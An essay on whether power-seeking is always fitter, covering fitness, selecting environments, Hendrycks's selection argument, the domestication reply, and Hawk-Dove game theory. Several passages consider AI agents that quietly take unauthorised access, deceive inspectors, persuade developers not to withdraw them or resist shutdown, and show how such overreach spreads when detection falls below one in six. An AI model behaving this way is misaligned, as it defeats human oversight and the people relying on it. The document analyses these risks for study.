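# Is power-seeking always the fitter trait? How the selecting environment decides

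## What do "fitness" and "power-seeking" mean?

In natural selection, some inherited traits become more common and others rarer because their carriers differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Biologists track this process with a quantity called fitness. Power-seeking is a disposition to acquire control over resources or other agents, and people attribute it to chimpanzees, politicians, companies and AI systems. Many arguments about evolution, politics and AI assume that whoever seeks power, or acts selfishly, will outcompete everyone else in any environment. That is a claim about fitness, which is harder to define than it seems.

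A workable definition of a trait's fitness is the expected rate at which it leaves copies of itself or persists in a given environment, compared with the alternatives present.

### Why fitness is an expectation

Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, explain why philosophers stopped defining fitness as an organism's actual number of offspring, a simpler definition that doesn't involve expectations. Under that definition, "the fitter organisms out-reproduce the less fit" means that the organisms that reproduce more reproduce more, which is true but explains nothing. The definition also leaves no room for luck. When lightning kills one of two identical squirrels, the survivor has done better without being any fitter. Biologists use "drift" to mean change that comes from this kind of luck. Drift matters most in small populations, for the same reason that the share of heads tends to stray further from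 half in three coin tosses than in three hundred.

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed solving this by treating fitness as a propensity, like the solubility of salt. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water. Likewise, an organism has some probability of leaving no offspring, some probability of leaving one, and so on, however many it actually leaves. Its expected number of offspring is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by its probability.

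The famous power-seekers are nearly all winners. A conqueror who dies in bed with forty children shows only one possible outcome of ambition like his. To learn whether such ambition was fit, one would also need to know what happened to the other men who tried it, including those whose rivals killed them at twenty.

The propensity view makes fitness hard to measure. As Ramsey and Pence point out, a confident estimate needs many similar organisms in similar environments, and field biologists seldom have them. There is also a dispute over whether fitness causes anything or is only a statistical summary of what many different causes did. Ramsey and Pence describe the whole debate as unsettled, but whether power-seekers win does not depend on how it is resolved.

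### The environment that does the selecting

Soot darkened the trees around England's industrial cities, and dark moths became common there because birds found them harder to spot. When the air cleared, pale moths came back. The fitness of dark coloring changed with the environment, even though the coloring stayed the same.

*Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection* (Jeler 2024) describes three kinds of environment that Brandon distinguished in 1990. The external environment is everything outside the organisms. The ecological environment is the part of it that affects how many offspring a given type can expect. The selective environment includes only the factors that affect the types differently, so that one gains on another. For example, two kinds of plant might grow all over a hill with a sunny side and a shaded side, and both might do better in the sun. If one kind outdoes the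 other by the same proportion on both sides, the hill is a single selective environment despite the shade. If its lead is slight in the sun and large in the shade, the hill contains two selective environments.

A drought that halves every family's brood, bullies and peacemakers alike, harms the population but doesn't affect which of the two spreads. A neighbour who retaliates only against bullies can strongly affect which spreads. "Selecting environment" will mean everything that determines which traits spread: resources, rivals, partners, punishers, and any people or rules that select among them. Because rivals and partners are part of the environment, it can change as a trait becomes common, which biologists call frequency dependence.

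Brandon went further and required every claim about selection to refer to one homogeneous selective environment. Roberta Millstein objected in 2014 that such a claim should refer to a population, even if its surroundings vary. Jeler finds her arguments against Brandon inconclusive, but accepts that one must specify the population before identifying its selective environment. Either way, the claim that aggression is advantageous is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and where.

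### Grabbers and sharers

The environment can change which trait is fitter. In an invented example, a population starts with equal numbers of grabbers, which take what they can from their neighbours, and sharers, which don't. Each sharer leaves an average of 1.0 copies of itself per generation in both environment A and environment B. Each grabber leaves 1.2 in environment A but only 0.8 in environment B, where victims hit back.

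After ten generations in A, there are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, grabbers for every sharer, so grabbers make up about 86% of the population. After ten generations in B, there are 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, grabbers for every sharer, and grabbers have fallen to about 10% of the population.

If the two environments alternate, one generation of A and then one of B, grabbers lose 4% of their number every two generations, because growth multiplies and 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Sharers hold steady, even though the grabber's average of (1.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.0 is the same as the sharer's. If the two types start in equal numbers, grabbers make up about 45% of the population after ten generations and about 11% after a hundred. To break even, they would need environment A roughly 55% of the time.

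Brandon made the same point with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* repeats. One organism has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but the encyclopedia gives 512 descendants for the steady type after ten generations and 243 for the variable one. (The steady type would actually have 1,024 after ten generations and 512 after nine, so the gap is if anything wider.) The right average for quantities that multiply is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. The alternating grabber's geometric mean is √0.96, or about 0.98.

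Variation from place to place does not always seem to have the same effect as variation from year to year, despite the claim in the same entry that it does. Suppose A and B lie side by side, and in each generation half the young grabbers land in A and half in B before everyone mixes again. The good and bad results then add up within a generation instead of multiplying across generations. Half of 1.2 plus half of 0.8 is 1.0, so grabbers stay at 50%, whereas they slowly decline when the same two environments alternate over time in the same proportions.

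Organisms can sometimes choose their surroundings, too. In a case that Jeler adapts from Brandon, two types of insect lay their eggs in two fields with different plants, and larvae of both types survive better in one of the fields. The first type lays 80% of its eggs in the better field, while the second splits its eggs evenly. The two types survive equally well within each field, but the first is fitter overall. If 60% of larvae survived in the better field and 40% in the other, the first type would average 56% survival and the second 50%. Similarly, a grabber that could tell A from B and head for A would do better than one that couldn't.

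All this makes a single formula for fitness hard to write down. Brandon's attempt, in 1990, was a schema:

adaptedness = Σ P(Q)·Q − f(E, σ²)

Here Q is a possible number of offspring and P(Q) is the probability of leaving that number, so the sum is the ordinary expected value. The second term, f, is a correction that depends on the environment E and on the variance σ², which measures how much offspring numbers vary. Brandon admitted that nobody can specify f before looking at the case. Critics reply that f will need more and more terms, because each reproductive strategy leads competitors to develop counter-strategies. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a different solution in 2013. They take the logarithm of the number of descendants, average it over all the futures a lineage might have, divide by the number of generations, and find the limit as the number of generations goes to infinity.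 Converted from a logarithm back into a growth rate, the result is 0.98 per generation for the alternating grabber and 1.00 for the sharer. When conditions change over time, "expected rate" means this long-run growth rate.

### A measure, and nobody's goal

Fitness doesn't have to be something that organisms, or evolution itself, are trying to increase. A breeder who likes pale moths might breed from nine in ten of her pale ones and half of her dark ones, with each moth she uses leaving ten young of its own colour. Pale moths then leave an average of 9 young and dark moths 5, and those averages are the fitness of each colour in her shed. They reflect how strongly she favours pale moths, though she may never have heard of fitness. If she favours dark moths just as strongly next spring, the two figures will swap.

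If hungry birds replace the breeder, the arithmetic stays the same, but nobody is aiming at any colour of moth. "Evolution maximises fitness" is passable shorthand for this if one remembers that the favoured trait can change from one decade to the next. Selection doesn't even reliably raise a population's average output. A bush that grows a trunk can shade out its neighbours and spread at their expense, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other, and each may bear less fruit than the bushes did.

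The same goes for the drives that selection produces in minds. Animals have hunger, jealousy and attachment to their young because these drives went along with leaving descendants in the environments where their ancestors lived. Few animals, if any, want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. So a trait can spread without its bearers caring whether it spreads, and we can't infer an agent's motive, meaning what it is trying to bring about, just from the fact that its behaviour is fit. The example of the grabbers above doesn't specify their motive. They might be greedy, frightened or feeding a large family.

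### Four things that go by one name

Having power, wanting more of it, caring for nobody and fighting unfairly are four separate things. People who worry about power-seeking often have in mind a character who combines all four, and such characters do exist.

Having power depends on a person's position, so someone can have it without being power-seeking. For example, a nurse who inherits a controlling stake in her uncle's shipping firm has plenty of power, even if she never wanted it and votes the shares as the crew's pension trustees advise.

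Power-seeking is a disposition, and someone can have it without gaining any power. For example, a woman might stand for the town council three times because she wants a flood wall built for the houses by the river, and lose each time. She is still seeking power, because she wants control over the town's budget, even though she wants it for other people's sake and pursues it peacefully.

Selfishness means giving no weight to the interests of others. A man is being selfish if he steps around a stranger lying on the pavement because stopping would make him late. He has no power over anyone, doesn't want any, and doesn't use force to hurt anyone.

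Aggression is behaviour that takes or holds something by force, threat or harassment. A well-studied human case is the honour culture, in which custom approves of answering insults with violence. Desmond discusses honour cultures in *The Generalized Selective Environment*, drawing on Stefan Linquist's work. They appear to be more common among herders than among people who live by gardening. Livestock are easy to steal, herding families live far apart, and no court or council is close enough to put things right, so an unanswered insult can lead to theft. A poor herder might beat a man for insulting him because his children depend on his few animals for food. He is aggressive, but he isn't selfish, has almost no power, and wants no more animals than he has.

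The herder's case also shows that the fitness of aggression, like that of moth colour, depends on the surroundings. Desmond notes that violent reactions also multiply feuds and harmful misunderstandings. Where goods are hard to carry off, or a court is near, aggression has less benefit to offset these harms.

The four often occur together, but how often is a factual question that can't be settled by definition. That control over resources is useful doesn't imply that ruthless agents will come to dominate, which is a different claim.

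### Things that don't breed

The idea of fitness applies to customs, firms and AI models, even though they have no offspring, because people copy them, keep them or drop them. Villagers imitate a custom or let it lapse. A firm opens branches or goes bankrupt, and competitors borrow its methods. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, which its developer can easily copy, retrain into an altered successor, or withdraw. If some models habitually acquire more access to computers than their tasks require, the fitness of that habit is the expected rate at which it appears among the models people keep using, compared with the habits of other models. Training also strengthens some tendencies in a model and weakens others before anyone decides whether to release it.

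The fitness of a custom or practice is separate from the fitness of the people or organizations that follow it. A custom of answering insults with violence could spread from valley to valley even if it shortened the lives of the men who followed it, as long as others adopted it faster than its followers died. The custom would then be fit, even though following it would reduce a man's own chances of leaving children. A company's way of running its warehouses can likewise stay in use for decades after the company fails.

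It is also harder to say where the environment begins. Desmond asks what selected Newton's mechanics over Aristotle's. Scientists' minds played a part, since people had to find the theory convincing, but so did the actual behaviour of moving bodies, or the theory would have been only a fashion. Beavers pose a milder version of the puzzle. A dam is partly the beaver's own work, yet it can outlast its builder and become part of the surroundings for later generations. A moral norm or a corporation, by contrast, exists only through people, and those people are also a large part of what selects it. Desmond concludes that "selective environment" does not refer to any single kind of thing outside biology. In all its uses, the term helps explain how well something fits its circumstances without appealing to anyone's agency.

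That last condition fits AI models poorly, because people at specific companies decide which models to keep or scrap. The simplest solution is to count those people, and the rules they follow, as part of the selecting environment, as the moth breeder was. But the moths could not change the breeder's taste, whereas a firm can lobby to have its regulator abolished, and a sufficiently persuasive AI model might talk its developers out of withdrawing it. To judge whether a power-seeking firm or model is fit, we therefore have to describe the selecting environment as it is after that firm or model has changed it.

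## Why do people think power-seeking wins everywhere, and where does the argument fail?

Most claims that power-seekers always win rest on two different arguments. The selection argument is that if ruthless variants leave more copies than gentle ones, any population under competition will become ruthless. The planning argument is that power will probably help an agent get whatever it wants. People often treat these as one argument, although either could be right if the other were wrong.

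### The argument from selection

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the selection argument its best-known recent form. He was writing about AI, but much of his reasoning would also apply to firms or animals. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970: members of a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit the traits that made their parents succeed or fail. When all three hold, natural selection occurs, whether the population consists of finches, folk songs or computer programs.

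The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out Hendrycks's reasoning before criticising it. As numbered premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread further than others.
2. Companies and governments compete so hard over AI that selection, more than anybody's wishes, will decide which systems spread.
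3. Selection tends to favour variants that preserve themselves, gather resources and disregard others. Altruism evolves only in special conditions, such as close kinship or the prospect of a returned favour, and those conditions won't hold between humans and far more capable AI systems.
4. So the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish and power-seeking.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Hendrycks has a good argument for it. An agent that breaks the law only when it expects to get away with it can do everything that a law-abiding agent can, and a few things more, so it should usually do at least as well. People seldom trade favours with ravens, because ravens have little to offer, and a sufficiently capable AI system might have just as little reason to trade favours with people.

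Hendrycks calls any behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whatever the motive. A program that takes over a clerk's job is selfish in this sense, even if it doesn't understand that it is displacing anyone. This is very different from giving no weight to the interests of others. He also claims only a tendency, and he grants that hoarding power can sometimes lower an agent's fitness. The claim that power-seeking wins in every environment is cruder than his, but it is the one people tend to repeat.

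### The argument from usefulness

The argument from planning is called instrumental convergence, and it comes mainly from Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). In Bostrom's version, some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine designed to prove theorems and one designed to plant forests could both use more money and more computers, and both would make little progress if someone switched them off.

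Instrumental convergence is a claim about goals. It would apply to any machine that could plan, even one alone on a planet, with no population, copying or rivals. Selection can work without planning, so a bacterium can evolve to poison its neighbours without wanting anything. Boudry and Friederich therefore reply only to the argument from selection. Even if they succeeded completely, the argument from instrumental convergence would still stand.

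### Counting the failed bids

Much of the everyday appeal of both arguments comes from survivorship bias. We look at the people and organisations that hold power now and forget the others that tried and failed, as with the conqueror who died in bed.

Suppose a country has 400 bakery chains with two shops each. Half of them carry on as before, and the other half borrow heavily and try to take over the trade. Of the 200 ambitious chains, 150 go bankrupt, 45 end up with the two shops they started with, and 5 grow to fifty shops each. The five largest chains are now all power-seekers, and a magazine that profiles them will find ambition in every one. But the ambitious chains as a group have gone from 400 shops to 340, while the modest ones still have 400.

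The example could easily have favored ambition. If the five winners had reached 62 shops each, ambition would have broken even, and with more than 62 it would have come out ahead. So counting the failures doesn't settle whether power-seeking is fit, because that also depends on how much the winners gain.

The same bias can affect impressions of AI. The public mostly sees models that developers chose to release. If a developer scrapped a version because it kept taking access that nobody had given it, few outsiders would hear of it. But if a released model took such access and nobody noticed, people would overlook that success too.

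Even a fair count can mislead if it covers only one group, because a trait can outcompete the alternatives within every group while groups where it is common lose ground to others. Hendrycks uses the example of male lions to show how selection rewards violence. A male that kills cubs fathered by other males can mate with their mothers sooner. This shows how a killer can out-reproduce the males around him, but not how groups with many killers fare against other groups.

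### Useful to the agent, or good for its copies?

Money would help a bank clerk do nearly anything she might want, but that doesn't mean clerks who steal from the till keep their jobs longer than clerks who don't. Power's usefulness depends on what the agent wants, but power-seeking spreads or dies out according to how everyone else responds to it. A trait can also spread without serving its bearer's goals. Cocker spaniels, for example, owe much of their success to floppy ears, which don't help a spaniel get anything it wants.

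Even if power is useful for most goals, one would still need to show that agents that seek it are copied or retained more often than agents that don't. Sometimes they are. An AI agent that acquires more computing power may finish its work sooner, and its owner may buy more copies of it. But if the owner finds out where the computing power came from and objects, the same behaviour may get the agent withdrawn.

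The usefulness argument has problems even before we consider selection. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that Bostrom's formulation makes easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may turn down something very useful for one of them because it would harm the others.

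Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents would seek power. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, the universe consists of separate regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources among them to get the highest total score. The agent will drain any region whose condition it doesn't care about whenever the resources would add more to its score elsewhere. The deduction is reasonable, but most of the danger comes from assuming that the agent is indifferent to the region where people live.

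Thorstad makes five objections to theorems of this kind:

- Some of them prove less than the argument requires, for example that an agent has reason to keep its options open or avoid shutdown.
- They treat the agent as clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model its mind with simple forms of reinforcement learning, meaning learning by trial, error and reward.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent.
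- Some of the threats they describe have simple technical fixes.
- They often concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation, which leaves open how other agents would behave.

These objections mostly concern the burden of proof. They don't show that AI agents will leave power alone, and the one about cleverness seems the least troubling for the other side, since an agent could understand that people would object and still not care. Thorstad accepts that someone might argue for this, but not that anyone can simply assume it. The objection about designers bears most directly on fitness. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that shuffling which outcomes get which scores can turn any desirable reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour, into many undesirable ones. But developers choose reward functions, however badly, and also choose which of the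 resulting systems to keep, so the theorem is less alarming than it might be if they picked reward functions at random.

### Which kind of competition?

Hendrycks's premise about competition is about how intense it is. Intense competition makes selection strong, but it doesn't determine which traits are favored. Sprinters and chess players both compete intensely, but they need different traits to win.

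Boudry and Friederich develop this point with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed thinking of evolving populations as points in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a way in which a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection. One is how faithful the copying is. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. A third is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success.

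A population of animals with many small, inherited variations is close to a textbook case of natural selection on most dimensions. Other cases meet only some of the conditions. Empires grow or shrink according to their strengths, but they have no clear moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses reproduce very well, but they make exact copies, so selection has no new variants to work on.

AI systems differ from animals in several of these respects. Engineers often make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen, while mutations are usually small and accidental. AI companies also borrow methods from their competitors, whereas animals inherit almost everything from their parents. Boudry and Friederich think this borrowing weakens the effect of natural selection. It does mean that AI development doesn't closely resemble the slow build-up of adaptations within one lineage.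 It's less clear that borrowing protects anyone, because a harmful behavior could also spread faster if companies all copied it from each other.

The difference that matters most to them is foresight. When developers choose which AI systems to build on, they can consider what the successors will be like, and regulators and customers influence the choice. Nobody chooses which wild animals survive in this way. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, since they require only that some variants do better than others, for whatever reason.

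Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection." He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes a farmer choosing which cows to breed, to argue that natural selection applies to AI. But his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from the wild, where nobody is choosing. Their objection seems right as far as the logic goes. Even if AI systems undergo selection, and selection without a selector tends to produce selfishness, it doesn't follow that AI systems will become selfish, because they may be selected by people.

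### Dogs, cats and airlines

Domestication is the obvious case where someone does the selecting. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Many dog breeds became meek and obedient because people killed dogs that attacked humans, or at least didn't breed from them. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, because most roam and choose their own mates.

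Docility can be an extremely fit trait under these conditions. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the world's mammals by weight. Cows did not gain their share of that total through dominance.

Domestication doesn't guarantee gentleness, however, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. The traits that spread depend on what the breeder wants. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army that keeps whichever AI systems are best at killing would have domesticated them in the technical sense, because it would control which ones it copied.

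AI companies differ from farmers in that they have competitors, and a market can produce results that nobody in it intended. Boudry and Friederich answer this objection with the history of two other dangerous technologies. Airlines have competed for decades, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer, though some critics had predicted that competition between suppliers would weaken its safety standards. If buyers want AI systems to be safe and obedient, and regulators insist on it, competition may make these systems safer and more obedient too.

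The comparison has limits, and Boudry and Friederich discuss two of them. AI has many more uses than a reactor, so it can go wrong in many more ways. It is also opaque, because engineers often can't explain why a system behaves as it does. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants for centuries without understanding genes, and that this ignorance didn't make the farmers' choices blind. But their own example of potatoes that unexpectedly turned poisonous suggests how a breeder can choose one trait and get another.

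Customers also have to know about a failure to punish it. Everyone finds out when an airliner crashes, but a customer may never find out that an AI agent kept a password it should have deleted. So the aviation case is good evidence that competition can reward safety when buyers care about it and failures are public, but weaker evidence about failures that stay hidden.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Boudry and Friederich. It argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes AI the opposite of selfish or dominant, and that the more realistic danger is flattery, since a chatbot that agrees with everything may confirm an unstable user's delusions. That is plausible for a chatbot whose users rate its replies, but a useful AI need not be submissive. A firm that sends an AI agent to negotiate against other firms may find a pushy one more useful than a meek one,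 at least as long as the agent isn't pushy toward the firm itself.

### What the reply concedes

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that in one kind of environment, selection would probably produce AI systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. In that environment, systems would copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. For an extreme case, they cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines millions of robots in a walled jungle, fighting for control of the factory that makes more robots. A reckless person might set up something similar on purpose, or developers might let AI systems loose by mistake.

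They are less worried about AI systems that deliberately design their own successors, because foresight would still guide selection. But foresight made dogs gentle because the people breeding them wanted gentle dogs. If an AI system chose its successors according to its own preferences, the outcome would depend on those preferences, and its foresight wouldn't help us.

They also consider the objection that an AI system might hide its selfishness in order to pass inspection. In their view this comes close to arguing in a circle, since a system needs some selfishness before it has any to hide. That may be true of deliberate concealment. But inspectors who see only part of a system's behaviour can favour a deceptive variant that arose by accident, just as birds that hunt by sight can favour a moth that happens to look like bark. The moth has no plan to deceive them. (An agent that behaves well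 only for strategic reasons raises further problems.)

### How Hendrycks could answer

Hendrycks anticipated part of the domestication reply. He argued that the line between natural and artificial selection means little in AI development, because the people nominally in charge have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a less scrupulous system brings in more contracts and its methods stay hidden, the buyer will renew the subscription, even if nobody wanted an unscrupulous system. A developer who insists on docility may lose customers to one who doesn't.

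Hendrycks also expects races to weaken supervision. Checking an agent's work takes time, and after a year without trouble a manager may stop checking. In wartime the pressure could be much worse. He imagines commanders who put the chance of losing control of autonomous weapons at 10%, but expect certain defeat if the enemy uses such weapons and they don't. They might well accept the risk and use the weapons.

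Whether power-seeking spreads can depend on how often it is caught. Suppose that AI agents which quietly take more access than they should get more done, so customers order 20% more copies of them. If inspectors find and withdraw one in five of these agents in each round of orders, the overreaching agents spread at a rate of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, compared with 1.0 for the obedient ones, and gradually disappear. If a race leads the company to cut inspections and only one in ten is caught, the rate rises to 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and they gradually take over, even though customers' preferences haven't changed. The tipping point is a detection rate of one in six.

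These answers weaken the more relaxed versions of the domestication reply, but they depend on particular facts about buyers and inspectors. Hendrycks may be right that AI companies face strong pressure to cut corners, and if so, power-seeking may well spread among their products. It would spread because people pay for its results and fail to notice or punish it, and those conditions belong to one selecting environment and could change.

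### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to identify more precisely what does the selecting. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems comes from training, in which gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score on an objective. Competition or cooperation with other adaptive agents could add to that pressure. So for now, whether a model becomes power-seeking may depend more on what its training rewards than on competition with other models.

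Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI programs that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get. Humans therefore control reproduction, which Boudry and Friederich require for domestication. The programs form a branching tree, and a program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean across generations of its descendants' average fitness in each generation.

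In Harris's model, fitness need not rise over time, because a successful program may design poor successors. It does converge on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which roughly means a line of descendants just like it. Humans decide what counts as fit, but if they judge programs partly by impression, a program's fitness becomes the sum of how useful it is and how well it deceives its evaluators. Selection then favours deception as well as usefulness, so control over reproduction is not enough to produce honest programs. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective performance in a well-defined task instead of human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any ability to adapt to what humans do, so either could cause further problems.

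In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI that helps people even though helping slows its own copying. The helpful systems need some advantage that their competitors don't get. If they make humanity richer and humanity then buys more AI of every kind, the unhelpful systems share the benefit without copying themselves more slowly.

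Lo and Zhao argue that shared breakdowns could lead selection to favor helpfulness over power-seeking. Many copies of an AI system may run on the same software and hardware, so one failure can disable many at once, and humans do much of the work of restoring them. If humans favor the systems that have helped them, being helpful improves a system's chance of being restored.

An invented example shows how the insurance could outweigh slower growth. Suppose self-directed systems grow by 20% in a normal generation and helpful ones by 10%, but every tenth generation both break down instead of growing. Humans then restore half of the helpful systems and a tenth of the self-directed ones. After ten generations, the helpful population is about 18% larger than it was at the start, and the self-directed population has shrunk by almost half. If humans can't tell the two apart and restore half of each,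 the self-directed population grows to about 2.6 times its original size, far more than the helpful one.

The advantage in Lo and Zhao's model thus depends on humans recognising which systems have helped them and on AI continuing to need human repairs. Selection may undermine both conditions. AI lineages that learn to restore themselves no longer need those repairs. Identifying helpful systems takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still benefit, so fewer and fewer may bother. Harsh penalties for self-directed systems don't necessarily solve the problem, because when evaluation is imperfect, they can make looking compliant or evading control more advantageous than complying.

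## When does fighting pay, and when does it provoke retaliation?

The simplest penalty for aggression is the victim hitting back, which requires no breeder or inspector. Whether that stops aggression from spreading depends on how damaging a fight is, how many others would also hit back, and whether the two will meet again.

Biologists came to this question by asking why animals hold back in fights. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but they don't attack a rival who turns away and exposes his side. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, replied that selection for the good of a group is likely to work only in rather special circumstances, so restraint should also benefit the animal that shows it.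 They tested this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Hawks and doves

The best-known model from their work is the Hawk–Dove game, which has only two types of animal. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt. Doves display, but retreat if the other animal attacks. The animals meet in random pairs and compete for a prize that raises the winner's expected number of offspring by V. The loser of a real fight suffers an injury that lowers its expected number of offspring by C, so payoffs can be negative.

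Suppose that V = 4 and C = 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and the dove leaves with nothing. Two doves each win half the time without getting hurt, so each can expect 2. If fighting is much safer and C is only 2, just one of these payoffs changes:

| Encounter | Payoff if C = 10 | Payoff if C = 2 |
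|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | −3 | 1 |
| Hawk against dove | 4 | 4 |
| Dove against hawk | 0 | 0 |
| Dove against dove | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the share of hawks in the population. With C = 10, a hawk can expect −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p, and a dove can expect 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. The hawk's advantage is therefore 2 − 5p. When hawks are rare, they nearly always meet doves and do about twice as well as the doves do. When hawks make up 80% of the population, they mostly meet each other and average −1.6, while doves average 0.4. Both types average 1.2 when p = 2/5, so hawks increase up to 40% of the population and decrease above it. The stable share of hawks is V/C as long as C is larger than V.

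Whether hawks are fitter than doves depends on how many hawks there already are, a simple case of frequency dependence. Hawks also make everyone worse off, including themselves, because each member of an all-dove population would earn 2.

With C = 2, a hawk's advantage is 2 − p, which is positive however common hawks are. Hawks take over completely, and every animal ends up with 1 instead of 2. A lone dove would get 0, so no animal gains by being the first to stop fighting. The claim that aggression wins is therefore correct when there are only hawks and doves and fights do little harm compared with the value of the prize.

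Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy to describe where such a process can stop. Roughly, it is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. More exactly, write E(J, I) for what strategy J earns against strategy I. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J). The second condition is needed because a newcomer that does as well against the residents as they do against each other can become more common by luck. The residents must then do better against the newcomer than it does against itself.

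Hawk passes this test when C = 2, because a hawk among hawks earns 1 and a dove among hawks earns 0. Hawk fails when C = 10. Dove fails at both values of C, because a hawk among doves earns 4 and the doves earn 2. The stable strategy when C = 10 is to act like a hawk 40% of the time and like a dove otherwise.

### Animals that hit back

Doves are vulnerable because they always give way. A retaliator acts like a dove until the other animal attacks, and then it fights like a hawk. Two retaliators never start a fight, so they get 2 each. A hawk among retaliators ends up in a fight every time, so it gets −3 if C = 10 and 1 if C = 2. Both are less than 2, so hawks can't invade even when fighting does little harm.

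Retaliators can also displace hawks when C = 2. The first retaliator in a population of hawks earns 1, the same as the hawks. But once a few more appear by chance, retaliators sometimes meet each other and earn 2, so they do better than the hawks and spread. The takeover by hawks therefore depended on victims giving way as well as on fights doing little harm.

But doves can undermine the retaliators. As long as nobody attacks, the two behave identically and earn the same, so over a long peace, luck alone can make doves more common and even eliminate the retaliators. If doves make up a share d of the population and retaliators the rest, a hawk that arrives when C = 10 earns 4d − 3(1 − d) on average. That exceeds the 2 that doves and retaliators earn from each other once doves pass 5/7 of the population, or about 71%. With C = 2, the threshold is only a third.

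Maynard Smith and Price found something similar in their original computer simulation, which was more detailed than the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals took turns choosing a harmless tactic, a dangerous tactic or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch, and gained up to 20 for the time and energy saved by a short contest. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies, including Hawk, Retaliator, a timid one called Mouse, and Bully, which attacked first but gave up if its opponent kept fighting back. They simulated 2,000 contests for each possible pairing.

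In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse +19.5, so Hawk, the recklessly aggressive strategy, was not stable. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk averaged −18.1, a Bully 11.9, and a Retaliator and a Mouse 29.0 each. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy despite this tie, but it isn't quite one by their own formal definition, because Mouse and Retaliator also tie against Mouse.

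The tie matters because of the fifth strategy, Prober-Retaliator, which occasionally attacks without provocation, then continues if the victim doesn't respond and stops if it does. Probing helps only against Mouse. If Mice exceed about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the most common type. Real populations always include some young, old, sick or injured animals that can't fight back, so a little opportunistic aggression could persist even where all-out aggression fails.

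### When hitting back isn't enough

Two changes to the simulation would make Hawk stable. One is to raise the chance of serious injury from each dangerous move from 10% to 90%. The first blow then usually ends the fight, so the victim seldom gets to retaliate. In the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, a higher cost of injury reduces the share of hawks. Maynard Smith and Price suspect that species with such deadly weapons are rare, because selection would also act against killing one's relatives.

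The other change is to give retreating unharmed the same penalty as a serious injury. This would suit an animal whose reproduction depends entirely on one fight in its life, because it would have no later season in which to breed if it retreated.

Aggressors also benefit because an individual animal's best reply to a Hawk is to get out of its way. In the simulation, Mouse did better against Hawk than any other strategy. If animals could recognise and avoid reckless opponents, reckless animals would win prizes with few fights. Harmless animals would then gain by faking rage, and others would gain by calling their bluff. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that male elephants may have a signal that is hard to fake. During a periodic state called musth, a dark fluid runs down the male's face and other elephants avoid him. This raises his rank, and he may keep some of the gain after musth ends. Retaliation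 works against aggressors only if enough individuals retaliate, and each might prefer to leave that to others.

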